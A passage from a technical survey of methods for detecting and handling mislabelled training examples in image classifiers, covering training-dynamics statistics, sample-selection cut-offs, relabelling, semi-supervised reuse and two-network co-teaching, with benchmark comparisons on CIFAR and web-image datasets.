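| Mean loss | Running sum | 0.76 | 1.39 |
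| Area under the margin | Running sum | 0.13 | −0.73 |
| Mean confidence | Running sum | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Variability | Two running sums | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Forgetting events | Count and last result | 0 | 0 |
| First stable learning, *k* = 2 | Current streak and one epoch number | Epoch 5 | Epoch 6 |

Mean loss, margin and mean confidence all rank the pair correctly. First stable learning also ranks them correctly, but only by one epoch, and with *k* = 3 the mislabelled photograph would not yet have counted as stably learned. Both examples have the same number of forgetting events.

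### Counting wrong predictions

The simplest recent proposal drops the requirement that the model learn the label first. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts the epochs in which the prediction differs from the given label, Σ<sub>t</sub> 1[prediction(*t*) ≠ *y*], and calls each one a "wrong event". In the six-epoch example, the count is 3 for the hard clean photograph and 4 for the mislabelled one.

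The count starts to grow in the first epoch, when the number of forgetting events is still zero. It never falls, so later memorization can't erase it, and each epoch adds at most one. It requires storing only one integer per example.

They compared it with the current epoch's loss by training a ResNet-18 from random weights. The table shows how often each statistic ranked a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.50 is chance. "Similar-class" noise means each wrong label is a class related to the correct one.

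| Dataset and noise | Loss, epoch 20 | Loss, epoch 100 | Count, epoch 20 | Count, epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 60% | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, similar-class 40% | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent 40% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 60% | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, similar-class 40% | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
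| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent 40% | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Under symmetric noise, an early loss is almost as good as the count. The count helps most when wrong labels follow a pattern, and it keeps working after the loss stops being useful. It still misorders about a quarter of the pairs on CIFAR-100 with similar-class noise.

The same paper reports F-scores for selecting clean examples, but the precision and recall behind them make sense only if *wrong* labels are the target. On CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, at the lowest of three cut-offs, the F-score of the loss fell from 0.49 at epoch 10 to 0.38 at epoch 30 and 0.29 at epoch 60. The F-score of the count rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and then 0.70 at the same epochs.

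For that task, flagging every label in the dataset gives an F-score of 0.57, with a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 1. The count's F-score of 0.60 at epoch 10 is only slightly better. Its recall was 99%, but 57% of the labels it flagged were correct. With the highest cut-off at epoch 30, its precision was much higher, at 0.88, with a recall of 0.71. An F-score at a fixed cut-off depends on both the quality of the ranking and the choice of cut-off, which is a separate decision.

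Zhang and colleagues also used several of the older statistics in their own training method and compared the final test accuracy. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise and collected each statistic over one, two, four or eight epochs.

| Statistic | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at one epoch | 78.2% | 76.9% | 74.6% | 68.8% |
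| Moving average of the loss | 77.8% | 74.5% | 73.6% | 69.8% |
| First stable learning | – | 72.9% | 75.2% | 80.2% |
| Forgetting events | – | 67.0% | 73.2% | 81.7% |
| Wrong predictions | 82.7% | 83.6% | 82.6% | 81.5% |

The dashes mark cases where every example still had the value zero. By the eighth epoch, forgetting events had slightly overtaken wrong predictions, so the main advantage of counting wrong predictions over the older statistics is that it works earlier in training. With 60% symmetric noise, the plain loss did about as well as the count after two epochs (81.1% and 80.9%), but it had dropped to 76.3% by the eighth.

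A further experiment tested how much of the count's success comes from adding up history and how much from ignoring the size of each error. Under instance-dependent noise, replacing a single loss with the sum of losses raised test accuracy from 72.6% to 79.1%, and replacing the sum with the count raised it to 83.4%. The sum also gave more than half of the total gain under symmetric and similar-class noise. Logging the mean loss therefore already provides most of the benefit.

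### Trends in confidence gaps

Another option is to record the direction in which each prediction is moving. Early in training, the network's confidence usually rises fastest for the true class, even on difficult images. A blurred, correctly labelled photo of a dog may have a high loss for 30 epochs while the probability of "dog" rises steadily relative to every other class. For a cat labelled "dog", the probability of "dog" may also rise, but the probability of "cat" rises faster.

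Pan and colleagues turn this into a test. For each class *c* other than the given label *y*, they record the gap *d*<sub>c</sub>(*t*) = *p*<sub>y</sub>(*t*) − *p*<sub>c</sub>(*t*) at every epoch. The Mann–Kendall test then looks at every pair of epochs, adding 1 if the later gap is larger and subtracting 1 if it is smaller. With *n* epochs and a positive total *S*, the test statistic is

*Z* = (*S* − 1) / √[*n*(*n* − 1)(2*n* + 5)/18]

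An example passes if *Z* exceeds 2.33, the threshold for significance at the 1% level, for every rival class. Only the order of the values matters, so one extreme epoch has little influence.

The six-epoch example shows how the test can fail. The hard clean photograph's gap rises in all 15 pairs of epochs, which gives *Z* = 2.63. The mislabelled photograph's gap rises in 14 pairs and ties in one, which gives 2.44, so both pass. The mislabelled photograph's gap rose because the network was memorizing the wrong label. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their test would select wrong labels once these dominate the updates, and they rely on filtering during training to prevent that. The 1% level isn't a true error rate, because successive epochs of one training run are not independent. It works as an adjustable cut-off, and the results changed little between 1% and 10%.

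They train on every example that either the trend test or an existing filter accepts, so the test can keep examples that the filter would reject. One such filter fits two bell curves to the losses and keeps the examples that belong to the lower-loss curve. On CIFAR-100, adding the trend test to this filter raised the average share of correctly labelled examples that were kept from 69% to 82%. Test accuracy rose from 65.3% to 68.8% when 40% of labels had been changed to the next class in a group of five related classes, and from 60.2% to 62.7% with human labels.

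The test adds less to a filter based on AUM. With the same related-class noise, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.8%, but with 20% symmetric noise it stayed at about 72.5%. This fits the test's purpose, since symmetric errors leave few hard clean examples mixed up with wrong labels.

Storage is the main overhead, because the test keeps one gap per example, class and epoch. For CIFAR-100 over 200 epochs, that is a billion numbers, or 4 GB at four bytes each. For 1.28 million images, 1,000 classes and 90 epochs, it would be about 460 GB.

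### Entropy with a sign

Entropy, −Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub> ln *p*<sub>k</sub>, measures how undecided a prediction is. It is zero when the network is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, found that entropy fell steadily for correctly labelled medical images and stayed higher for mislabelled ones. It also stayed high for hard clean images, so their method gives entropy a positive sign in epochs when the prediction matches the given label and a negative sign when it doesn't. The signed entropy integral is the sum of these values over all epochs, and a low value suggests that the label is wrong. In the six-epoch example, it is −0.14 for the hard clean photograph and −0.69 for the mislabelled one.

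However, the more confidently the network contradicts the label, the less that epoch counts. With two classes, a network that gives the label a 1% probability contributes only −0.06, while one that is almost evenly split but leans against the label contributes nearly −0.69. This does no harm if predictions on mislabelled images stay uncertain, as they did on the medical data, but it could if the network quickly assigns the true class a probability near 1, which is common with symmetric noise in easy datasets.

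For the tests, the team took CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, and trained it for another 150 epochs. They added label errors to photographs of skin lesions and retinas and to microscope images of prostate tissue, choosing each wrong label from the classes that another network confused with the correct one. The table gives the F-score for finding wrong labels, first with these added errors at a noise rate of 40% and then on two datasets with real errors.

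| Dataset | Two-curve fit to the loss | Area under the margin | Signed entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 40% added noise | 48.9% | 64.5% | 75.0% |
| Retinas, 40% added noise | 56.5% | 60.6% | 68.4% |
| Prostate tissue, 40% added noise | 67.9% | 76.1% | 82.0% |
| Chest X-rays, labels taken from reports | 70.3% | 80.3% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 63.8% | 74.5% | 81.4% |

Both statistics that use the history did better than the loss in every row. On CIFAR-100, however, a method that doesn't use training dynamics reached 79.2%. It compares each image's label with the labels of similar images, using a pretrained model to measure similarity. This method is a strong alternative when a good pretrained model exists for the kind of data being checked.

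On the prostate images with 50% noise, removing either the sign or every epoch but the last made the statistic worse than flagging every label. The full version scored 81.9%, compared with 65.9% without the sign and 56.9% with the sign but only the last epoch. Flagging every label would have scored 66.7%. Li and colleagues did not test the sign without the entropy, which would amount to counting wrong predictions, nor did they include that count among the ten methods they compared. Their results therefore don't show whether adding entropy improves on the simpler count.

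The paper recommends summing over the whole run, but its results show that most of the evidence comes early. Using only the first 50 epochs gave 75.3%, while 50-epoch windows that started later gave between 50% and 57%. The paper also describes the method as stable at extreme noise rates, with F-scores of about 80 to 82% when 60, 70 or 80% of the labels were wrong. At noise rates of 70% and 80%, however, the method did worse than flagging every example, which would score 82% and 89% respectively.

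The extra computation is small. An epoch took 135.9 seconds instead of 127.6, about 6.5% longer, and the method stores only one running sum per example. Total training time was practically the same as with AUM.

### Matching the statistic to the budget and the noise

Saving the raw history is safer than committing to one statistic before training. Four numbers per example and epoch are enough for most purposes: the probability of the given label, its margin over the highest-scoring other class, the predicted class and the entropy. For 50,000 examples and 200 epochs, that is 40 million numbers, or about 160 MB. You can later compute every statistic above from these numbers, except the trend test and second-split forgetting.

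For a short run with a pretrained model and errors spread over many classes, the loss after one or two epochs is a reasonable choice. If the errors follow a pattern, the count of wrong predictions is better, and it also depends less on when the run stops. Over two epochs the count can only be 0, 1 or 2, so many examples will tie, and the mean loss can break those ties.

For a normal training run, AUM is the best-supported default. Pan and colleagues and Li and colleagues, who proposed competing methods, both found it a strong baseline in their own experiments. It also identifies the rival class, which helps anyone rechecking the label. Under look-alike noise, no ranking here is accurate enough to justify deleting examples without a person rechecking them. If the filter discards too many hard but correctly labeled examples and there are few classes, the trend test can recover some of them,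 provided it starts before the model memorizes the wrong labels.

First stable learning and second-split forgetting make sense when rare examples are valuable enough to justify much longer training. Neither forgetting events nor first stable learning suits a run of a few epochs. All of these statistics, like the loss, are best compared among examples with the same given label, and Zhang and colleagues fit their count separately for each class.

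The favourable results for wrong-prediction counts, confidence trends, signed entropy, *Self-Filtering* and *Late Stopping* all come from the teams that proposed them, who also chose the settings for the rival methods. Once the training history is saved, comparing two or three of the statistics on a few hundred hand-checked labels from the dataset being used takes little effort and gives better evidence than any of those results.

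## Deciding how many examples to keep and what to do with the rest

The statistics above rank the examples, but choosing which ones to train on also requires a cut-off. The right number to keep depends on the noise rate and on how much the losses of correct and wrong labels overlap. We also have to decide what to do with the rejected examples, because a photograph can be useful for training even if its label is wrong.

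### A fixed share of every batch

Co-teaching, the two-network method of Han and colleagues, makes the cut inside each mini-batch. At epoch *T*, it keeps this share of the examples, starting with the lowest losses:

*R*(*T*) = 1 − *τ* · min(*T*/10, 1)

Here *τ* is the noise rate, which the experiments assume is known. With *τ* = 0.45 and batches of 128, the method keeps about 99 examples per batch at epoch 5 and about 70 from epoch 10 on. The method keeps nearly all examples at first because a network hardly memorizes wrong labels in its first epochs, and it reduces the share before the network memorizes many of them.

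How quickly the share falls made little difference on MNIST, a dataset with 60,000 handwritten digits for training. Han and colleagues tried nine schedules under 45% pair noise. The fastest reached the full cut at epoch 3 by their formula, and the slowest had not reached it after 200 epochs. Eight of the nine gave test accuracies between 87.3% and 88.4%. The other one fell between those extremes in pace but gave 75.6%, and the paper doesn't explain why.

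The size of the final cut mattered far more. The table shows test accuracy on MNIST with *τ* set to different multiples of the true noise rate.

| *τ* relative to the true rate | Pair noise, 45% | Symmetric noise, 50% | Symmetric noise, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 75.9% | 94.9% |
| 0.75 | 77.9% | 82.0% | 96.3% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 91.3% | 97.3% |
| 1.25 | 97.9% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| 1.5 | 69.5% | 79.4% | 99.4% |

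When the assumed noise rate is half the true rate under pair noise, the method keeps 99 examples per batch, but only about 70 examples in the whole batch have correct labels. It therefore keeps at least 29 wrong labels in a typical batch, even if it ranks the examples perfectly.

The exact rate is not the best setting either, partly because batches differ. A batch of 128 has 70 correct labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so 70 is the wrong number to keep in more than nine batches out of ten. Keeping 70 examples includes at least six wrong labels when the batch has only 64 correct ones, and discards at least six correct labels when it has 76. Even with a perfect ranking, about 3% of the selected examples would have wrong labels. A real ranking makes more mistakes, but many of the wrong labels it selects are near the cut-off, and keeping slightly fewer examples removes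 them.

Han and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy at 1.5 times the true rate to a shortage of training data. But under pair noise, that setting still leaves about 19,500 digit images, which should be plenty for such an easy dataset. It seems more likely that the selection removed three of the ten digits entirely, which would explain a score near 70%.

These results favour slightly overestimating the noise. With 400 hand-checked labels and a true rate of 45%, the estimate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so it will rarely be off by more than a ninth of the true rate. With 100 labels the standard error doubles, and an unlucky estimate can be a fifth too low, which is close to the setting that lowered accuracy by 10 points. The best multiple for pair noise, 1.25, comes from test accuracy on one easy dataset and may not suit other datasets.

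### Fitting two groups to the losses

Making the cut across the whole dataset removes the variation between batches. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) also avoids having to supply the noise rate. After every epoch, the method computes each example's loss and fits a mixture model, which treats the losses as draws from two overlapping distributions, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones. The fitting procedure computes the probability that each example belongs to each group, then uses these probabilities as weights to update each group's mean, spread and share of the dataset. It repeats these two steps up to ten times. The high-loss group's final share estimates the noise rate.

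Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an example with loss ℓ has a correct label:

P(correct | ℓ) = *π*<sub>c</sub> *f*<sub>c</sub>(ℓ) / [*π*<sub>c</sub> *f*<sub>c</sub>(ℓ) + *π*<sub>w</sub> *f*<sub>w</sub>(ℓ)]

Here *π*<sub>c</sub> and *π*<sub>w</sub> are the shares of the correct and wrong groups, and *f*<sub>c</sub> and *f*<sub>w</sub> are their density curves. Suppose 60% of examples are correctly labeled and their losses follow a bell curve with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2, while the losses of the other 40% follow one with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.6. At a loss of 0.7, the weighted densities are 0.162 for the correct group and 0.025 for the wrong group, so the label is correct with probability 0.86. At a loss of 0.9, the densities are 0.013 and 0.050, and the probability falls to 0.21. The two groups are equally likely at a loss of about 0.82, so a probability threshold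 of one half would put the cut there.

Researchers disagree about which curve to fit to the losses. Arazo and colleagues use beta distributions, which can be lopsided, because the losses of correct labels pile up near zero. With 80% noise on CIFAR-10, this improved the ranking of correct above wrong labels by about 5 percentage points over bell curves. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, returned to bell curves because they found that beta curves became too flat under asymmetric noise, where wrong labels go only to similar classes. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) favors beta curves for text. A histogram of the losses is a better guide to which curve to use than any of these preferences.

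The two groups merge as the network memorizes the wrong labels. Suppose the means in the example fall to 0.05 and 0.10, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.08. An average mislabelled example, with a loss of 0.10, then gets an estimated probability of 0.59 that its label is correct, so the filter keeps it. This can happen during warm-up under asymmetric noise. Li and colleagues found that most losses were close to zero after ten epochs on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise. For this kind of noise, they penalize confident predictions during warm-up, which spreads the losses out.

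The type of noise also affects how the losses are distributed. In Gui and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the losses formed two clear humps under symmetric noise, two indistinct ones under pair noise, and an irregular shape when errors affected only some classes. The fitting procedure returns two groups in every case, so on a dataset without any errors, the high-loss group would consist of examples that are correctly labeled but hard to learn.

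### Selecting within each given label

Fitting a single mixture to the whole dataset also involves comparing losses across given labels, which Gui and colleagues advise against on theoretical grounds. Their procedure ranks examples by mean loss within each given label and keeps somewhat fewer than the estimated number of correct labels. It keeps a fraction 1 − 1.2*η* of the examples when the noise rate *η* is at most one half, and 0.8(1 − *η*) when it is higher. At 40% noise, it keeps 52% of the examples, though 60% are correctly labeled.

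Every method keeps the full share of 1 − *η* so that the rankings can be compared fairly. The table shows label precision, the share of selected examples whose given label is right. The first column of percentages is the precision of keeping every example, calculated from the noise settings. "Redrawn" labels may be correct again by chance, and "similar-class" noise affects five of the ten classes.

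| Dataset and noise | No selection | Co-teaching | Mean loss, whole dataset | Mean loss, within each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 70% redrawn | 37% | 85.3% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 40% | 60% | 81.4% | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, similar-class 40% | 80% | 90.6% | 92.0% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% redrawn | 21% | 33.4% | 65.1% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-100, pair 40% | 60% | 65.2% | 68.8% | 69.7% |

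Ranking within each label makes a clear difference only when some classes are much noisier than others. In the similar-class row, it reduces the share of wrong labels among the selected examples from 8% to 5%. No method does well in the last row, where discarding two fifths of the data raises precision by less than ten points and three in ten selected labels are still wrong.

Gui and colleagues also varied how far the number of examples kept fell below the estimated number of correct labels. Under 40% pair noise on CIFAR-10, dropping 1.3 times the noise rate instead of the noise rate itself raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%. With half the labels redrawn, where losses separate correct from incorrect labels well, the gain was only 0.6 points, and under similar-class noise accuracy fell slightly. These runs reused the rejected images, so losing a correct label did less harm than it would if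 the image were discarded.

Keeping different shares of different classes creates a class imbalance. If the filter keeps 52% of the cats but all of the frogs, the network trains on nearly twice as many frogs as cats. Gui and colleagues therefore limit how many examples they take from the cleaner classes. With 40% similar-class noise, final accuracy was 90.6% with a moderate limit and 85.7% without one.

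### Methods that need no noise rate

Fitting a mixture requires computing every example's loss under the current network, so each image passes through the network at least twice per epoch. Jo-SNC, the method in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026), avoids the extra pass by selecting examples within each batch, but its thresholds apply to the whole dataset.

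Jo-SNC converts each prediction to a score between 0 and 1, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The score is one minus the divergence between the prediction and the given label. Leaving aside the method's smoothing of the labels, a given label with probability *p* has the score

½[(1 + *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *p*) − *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*]

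The score is 0.95 when the network assigns the given label a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 0.07 when it is 0.02. It ranks examples exactly as the loss does, but no single example can distort an average. The threshold for each class is a moving average of the mean score in that class, and it rises as the network improves. An example below the threshold can still pass if its ten nearest neighbours all have the same given label and their average score is high enough.

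Jo-SNC does not take the noise rate as an input, but its settings still depended on the noise rate. Sun and colleagues made the moving average slowest for 20% symmetric noise and fastest for 80%. A slower average holds the threshold at its low early value for longer, so Jo-SNC keeps more examples. Someone who doesn't know the noise rate would have to guess this setting.

*CA2C* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) needs no cut-off because it stops using the given labels after warm-up. One network learns from the two classes that a second network finds most probable for each image, and the second learns only which classes to rule out. The warm-up is critical because a wrong label that the networks memorize during it will reappear as a prediction.

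### Dropping, down-weighting and relabelling

Dropping the rejected examples is simple, but it removes more training data as the noise rate rises. At 70% noise, even a perfect filter would leave only 30% of the images.

Down-weighting reduces the influence of doubtful examples without removing them. Gui and colleagues apply it to the examples that pass the cut, with weights falling from 1 for the lowest mean loss in a class to 0.7 for the highest. Compared with equal weights, this raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points in three tests on CIFAR-10. Down-weighting takes little effort to add but can't make up for a badly chosen cut-off.

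Relabelling replaces part of the given label with the network's prediction. For a weight *w*, the new target is (1 − *w*) times the given label plus *w* times the predicted class. Arazo and colleagues set *w* to the mixture model's probability that the label is wrong. In the example above, a truck labelled "ship" with a loss of 0.9 has *w* = 0.79. If the network predicts "truck", the new target is 0.79 "truck" and 0.21 "ship".

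Weighting each prediction individually matters. An older method gives every prediction a weight of 0.2, and it hardly helped in tests by Arazo and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, its final accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 55.9% for ordinary training.

At high noise rates, most of the targets come from the network's own predictions, so it can reduce its loss by predicting the same class for every image. To prevent this, Arazo and colleagues add the penalty Σ<sub>c</sub> *q*<sub>c</sub> ln(*q*<sub>c</sub>/*h*<sub>c</sub>), where *q*<sub>c</sub> is the expected share of class *c* and *h*<sub>c</sub> is the network's average probability for it. With ten equally common classes, the penalty is zero if the average predictions are even, and 1.85 if one class averages 91% and the others 1% each. The method assumes that all classes are equally common, so the expected shares need adjusting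 for an unbalanced dataset.

### Reusing rejected examples without their labels

A filter can also discard a suspect label but keep the image. The image can then be used for semi-supervised learning, which trains on both labelled and unlabelled examples, usually by having the network guess the missing labels. Gui and colleagues tested this with MixMatch, a standard semi-supervised method, and the table shows the test accuracy. WebVision is a collection of images from web searches, about 20% of them mislabelled. They used 50 of its classes.

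| Dataset and noise | Rejected examples dropped | Rejected examples reused |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% redrawn | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 70% redrawn | 82.2% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 40% | 86.7% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100, pair 40% | 53.6% | 54.3% |
| WebVision | 65.6% | 66.6% |

The gain is largest when the filter rejects most of the images but the selected labels are fairly clean. On CIFAR-100 with pair noise, many selected labels are wrong, so a network trained on them makes unreliable predictions for the rest. On WebVision, most of the labels were correct to begin with, so there was less to gain. MixMatch also blends images and trains on several distorted copies of each, which can help even without unlabelled data. The comparison doesn't separate these effects, so reusing the rejected images may account for only part of the 9-point gain.

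DivideMix combines a mixture model, relabelling and an extended version of MixMatch. For CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Two networks train on all the data for ten epochs of warm-up.
2. At the start of each later epoch, each network computes the loss of every example, and a mixture of two bell curves converts the losses into probabilities that the labels are correct.
3. Examples with a probability of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the rest become unlabelled. Each network trains on the division made by the other.
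4. For each labelled example, the network averages its predictions on two randomly distorted copies. It then blends the given label with this average, using the probability from step 2 as the weight of the given label.
5. For each unlabelled example, both networks predict the class of two distorted copies, and the average of the four predictions becomes the new target.
6. The method sharpens the targets from steps 4 and 5 by squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to one.
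7. It blends each image and its target with another image and target from the batch. The first image always makes up at least half of the blend.
8. The network trains with cross-entropy on the labelled examples and squared error on the unlabelled ones. Squared error has an upper limit, so a wrong guess does less damage. The penalty against predicting a single class applies here too.

Suppose step 3 rejects an image of a truck labelled "ship", and the four predictions average 0.7 "truck", 0.2 "ship" and 0.1 "automobile". After sharpening, the target is 0.91 "truck", 0.07 "ship" and 0.02 "automobile", so the image now trains the model towards the correct class.

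The outcome is worse if the same truck passes with a probability of 0.6. Even if the network predicts 0.9 "truck" and 0.1 "ship", the blended label is 0.64 "ship" and 0.36 "truck", and sharpening raises "ship" to 0.76. The wrong label has less influence than in ordinary training, but it still makes up most of the target.

DivideMix itself estimates the noise rate, but several of its settings depend on the noise. Li and colleagues raise the threshold to 0.6 when 90% of labels are corrupted and penalize confidence during the warm-up when the noise is asymmetric. They also use a small validation set to choose the weight of the unlabelled examples from 0, 25, 50 and 150. Using the method on new data therefore still requires a hand-checked sample.

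### When a model confirms its own mistakes

All methods that train on their own selections or guesses can reinforce their errors. Suppose a truck labelled "ship" has a loss of 0.7 and passes the filter because the estimated probability that its label is correct is 0.86. The network then trains on "ship", and the loss falls to 0.4. At the next division, the estimated probability rises above 0.98, although there is no new evidence about the photograph. The same can happen with guessed labels. If the network mistakes a van for an automobile and trains on that guess, it will give the same answer with more confidence in the next epoch.

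DivideMix uses two networks partly because one may catch errors that the other has already fitted. Relabelling and reusing examples makes errors harder to find afterwards, because the training targets no longer match either the original labels or any human judgement. Saving the original label, the replacement and the epoch of each change lets someone check a sample later.

With open-set noise, some images belong to none of the listed classes, so any class guessed for them is wrong. To find these images, Jo-SNC compares the network's predictions for two distorted copies of each rejected image. If the predictions differ too much, it treats the image as outside the listed classes and trains the network only to rule out the least likely class. The other rejected images get soft labels that favour a few of the most probable classes. The test will misjudge some difficult images from the listed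 classes, because their predictions can also be unstable.

### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

The papers on CA2C and Jo-SNC compare many methods on the same benchmarks. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a small seven-layer network, and average test accuracy on three collections of web photographs (aircraft, birds and cars) with a larger pretrained network.

| Method | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 80% | Similar-class 40% | Web photographs |
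|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.1% | 4.4% | 27.3% | 61.9% |
| Co-teaching | 43.7% | 15.2% | 28.4% | 80.4% |
| DivideMix | 57.8% | 29.0% | 43.8% | 80.4% |
| CA2C, reported by Sheng and colleagues | 68.6% | 41.0% | 65.6% | 86.4% |
| CA2C, rerun by Sun and colleagues | 63.6% | 33.6% | 61.2% | – |
| Jo-SNC | 65.5% | 43.5% | 61.6% | 87.1% |

Jo-SNC leads in every column when compared with the rerun of CA2C, but with CA2C's original figures, it loses two of the three CIFAR-100 tests. The rerun used the published code with its default settings, and the two papers share two authors, yet the rerun's results differ from the original ones by 4 to 7 points. A gap of a few points between recent methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

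The choice of network can matter as much as the method. Gui and colleagues used a larger network and a method from 2021 to reach 74.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 20% of labels redrawn, which is higher than any result in the first column.

DivideMix, which reuses rejected images, ties with Co-teaching, which drops them, on the web photographs. On the 50-class WebVision benchmark, however, DivideMix scored 77.3%, Co-teaching 63.6% and Jo-SNC 82.6%, all with the same type of network. Gui and colleagues also reused rejected images with that type of network, but reached only 66.6% on WebVision. DivideMix's large lead over Co-teaching there must therefore come partly from something other than reusing rejected images, such as dividing the data again in every epoch.

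Filtering can also make a model worse. In Sheng and colleagues' comparison on Food-101N, Co-teaching scored only 61.9%, while ordinary training reached 84.5%, DivideMix 85.9% and CA2C 86.8%. They took most of the figures for competing methods from earlier papers and don't explain Co-teaching's low score. Comparison with an unfiltered run using the same network and training time would reveal such a failure. On a dataset like Food-101N, it would also show that the best method gains about 2 points over ordinary training.

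## Training two networks that select data for each other

Co-teaching and DivideMix train two networks because a network that selects its own training data reinforces its mistakes. It continues to train on wrong labels that it has already fitted. It can also repeatedly reject a difficult photograph with a correct label, because the photograph's loss stays high if the network never learns from it. A second network can stop both errors from repeating if it makes different mistakes.

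### Co-training with two views

Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed co-training in 1998 for tasks with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It needs two views of the data, which are separate sets of features that each contain enough information to classify an example. For a web page, one view is the words on the page and the other is the words that other pages use to link to it. A separate classifier learns from each view. Each classifier then labels the unlabelled pages it is most confident about, and the other trains on those labels.

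Ideally, the two views are independent among pages of the same class. Suppose the first classifier labels 1,000 pages and gets 100 wrong. If its mistakes are unrelated to the link text, the second classifier receives labels with 10% random noise and can still learn the correct pattern from the other 900 pages. If both classifiers read the same words, the 100 mislabeled pages probably share a feature, such as a misleading phrase, and the second classifier will learn to label pages by that phrase.

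The two classifiers also generally disagree less over time, because each one trains on examples that the other has labelled (Wang and Zhou, 2017, *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*).

Co-teaching has only one view of the data, because both networks train on the same pixels and the same given labels. The networks also have the same architecture, and they differ because they start from different random weights. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of co-training is hard to transfer to this setting, so the evidence for Co-teaching is experimental.

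### Decoupling and MentorNet

The design combines parts of two earlier methods. In *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017) train two networks on an example only when their predicted classes differ. If both networks classify a photograph of a truck as "truck", Decoupling skips it, even if its label is "ship". This avoids an update from a wrong label, and wrong labels produce most of the large gradients late in ordinary training.

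For a simple linear classifier on separable classes, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the number of updates is at most proportional to 1/(1 − 2*μ*)², where *μ* is the chance that a label is flipped. This limit is about 2.8 times higher than with clean data when *μ* is 0.2, and 100 times higher when *μ* is 0.45. They also show that stopping soon doesn't guarantee a good result, by constructing a case in which the two classifiers very probably end with an error of at least 1/8. Once both classifiers give the same wrong answer for an example, the rule never corrects it.

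The rule also doesn't filter out wrong labels among the examples on which the networks disagree. In Han and colleagues' tests, the examples Decoupling selected were no cleaner than the full dataset.

MentorNet, which Jiang, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains one network to select examples for another. Training the selecting network requires some clean data. Without any, MentorNet uses a fixed rule, such as keeping the examples with the lowest losses. In this "self-paced" version, a single network effectively selects its own data, so it is a useful control for measuring what a second network adds.

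### One mini-batch of Co-teaching

Co-teaching combines small-loss selection with an exchange between two networks, A and B. It processes each mini-batch as follows:

1. Both networks compute the loss of every example in the batch.
2. Each network selects the examples with its lowest losses. Both select the same number, which falls over the first epochs according to the schedule in the previous section.
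3. Network A updates its weights on the examples that B selected, using A's own predictions to compute the gradient.
4. Network B does the same with the examples that A selected.

The table shows an invented batch of six photographs, from which each network keeps four.

| Photograph | Given label | Loss in A | Loss in B | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear truck | Truck | 0.1 | 0.2 | Both |
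| Ship | Ship | 0.3 | 0.2 | Both |
| Cat | Cat | 0.2 | 0.4 | Both |
| Blurred truck | Truck | 0.9 | 0.5 | B |
| Automobile | Truck (wrong) | 0.6 | 1.5 | A |
| Truck seen from above | Ship (wrong) | 2.0 | 1.8 | Neither |

Network A has begun to fit the wrong label on the automobile. If it trained on its own selection, it would fit that label further and not train on the blurred truck. After the exchange, it trains on the blurred truck instead of the automobile.

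A sends the wrong label to B, where it has a stronger immediate effect. B gives "truck" a probability of 0.22 for the automobile, so the gradient on that label's logit is −0.78, compared with −0.45 in A. For the mistake to return to A, B would have to fit the label well enough to select it. One update is unlikely to do that, but if A selects the automobile in every epoch, B will eventually fit it. The exchange therefore slows the reinforcement of errors but doesn't prevent it.

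Both networks must process the full batch, so Co-teaching needs about twice the computation and memory of a single network that selects its own examples.

### Accuracy at the end of training

Han and colleagues trained each method for 200 epochs and averaged the test accuracy over the last ten epochs. The loss-correction method in the table estimates the noise transition matrix and uses it to adjust the network's predictions during training.

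| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Loss correction | Decoupling | Self-paced MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.5% | 6.6% | 48.8% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.9% | 59.8% | 51.5% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.3% | 84.6% | 80.4% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
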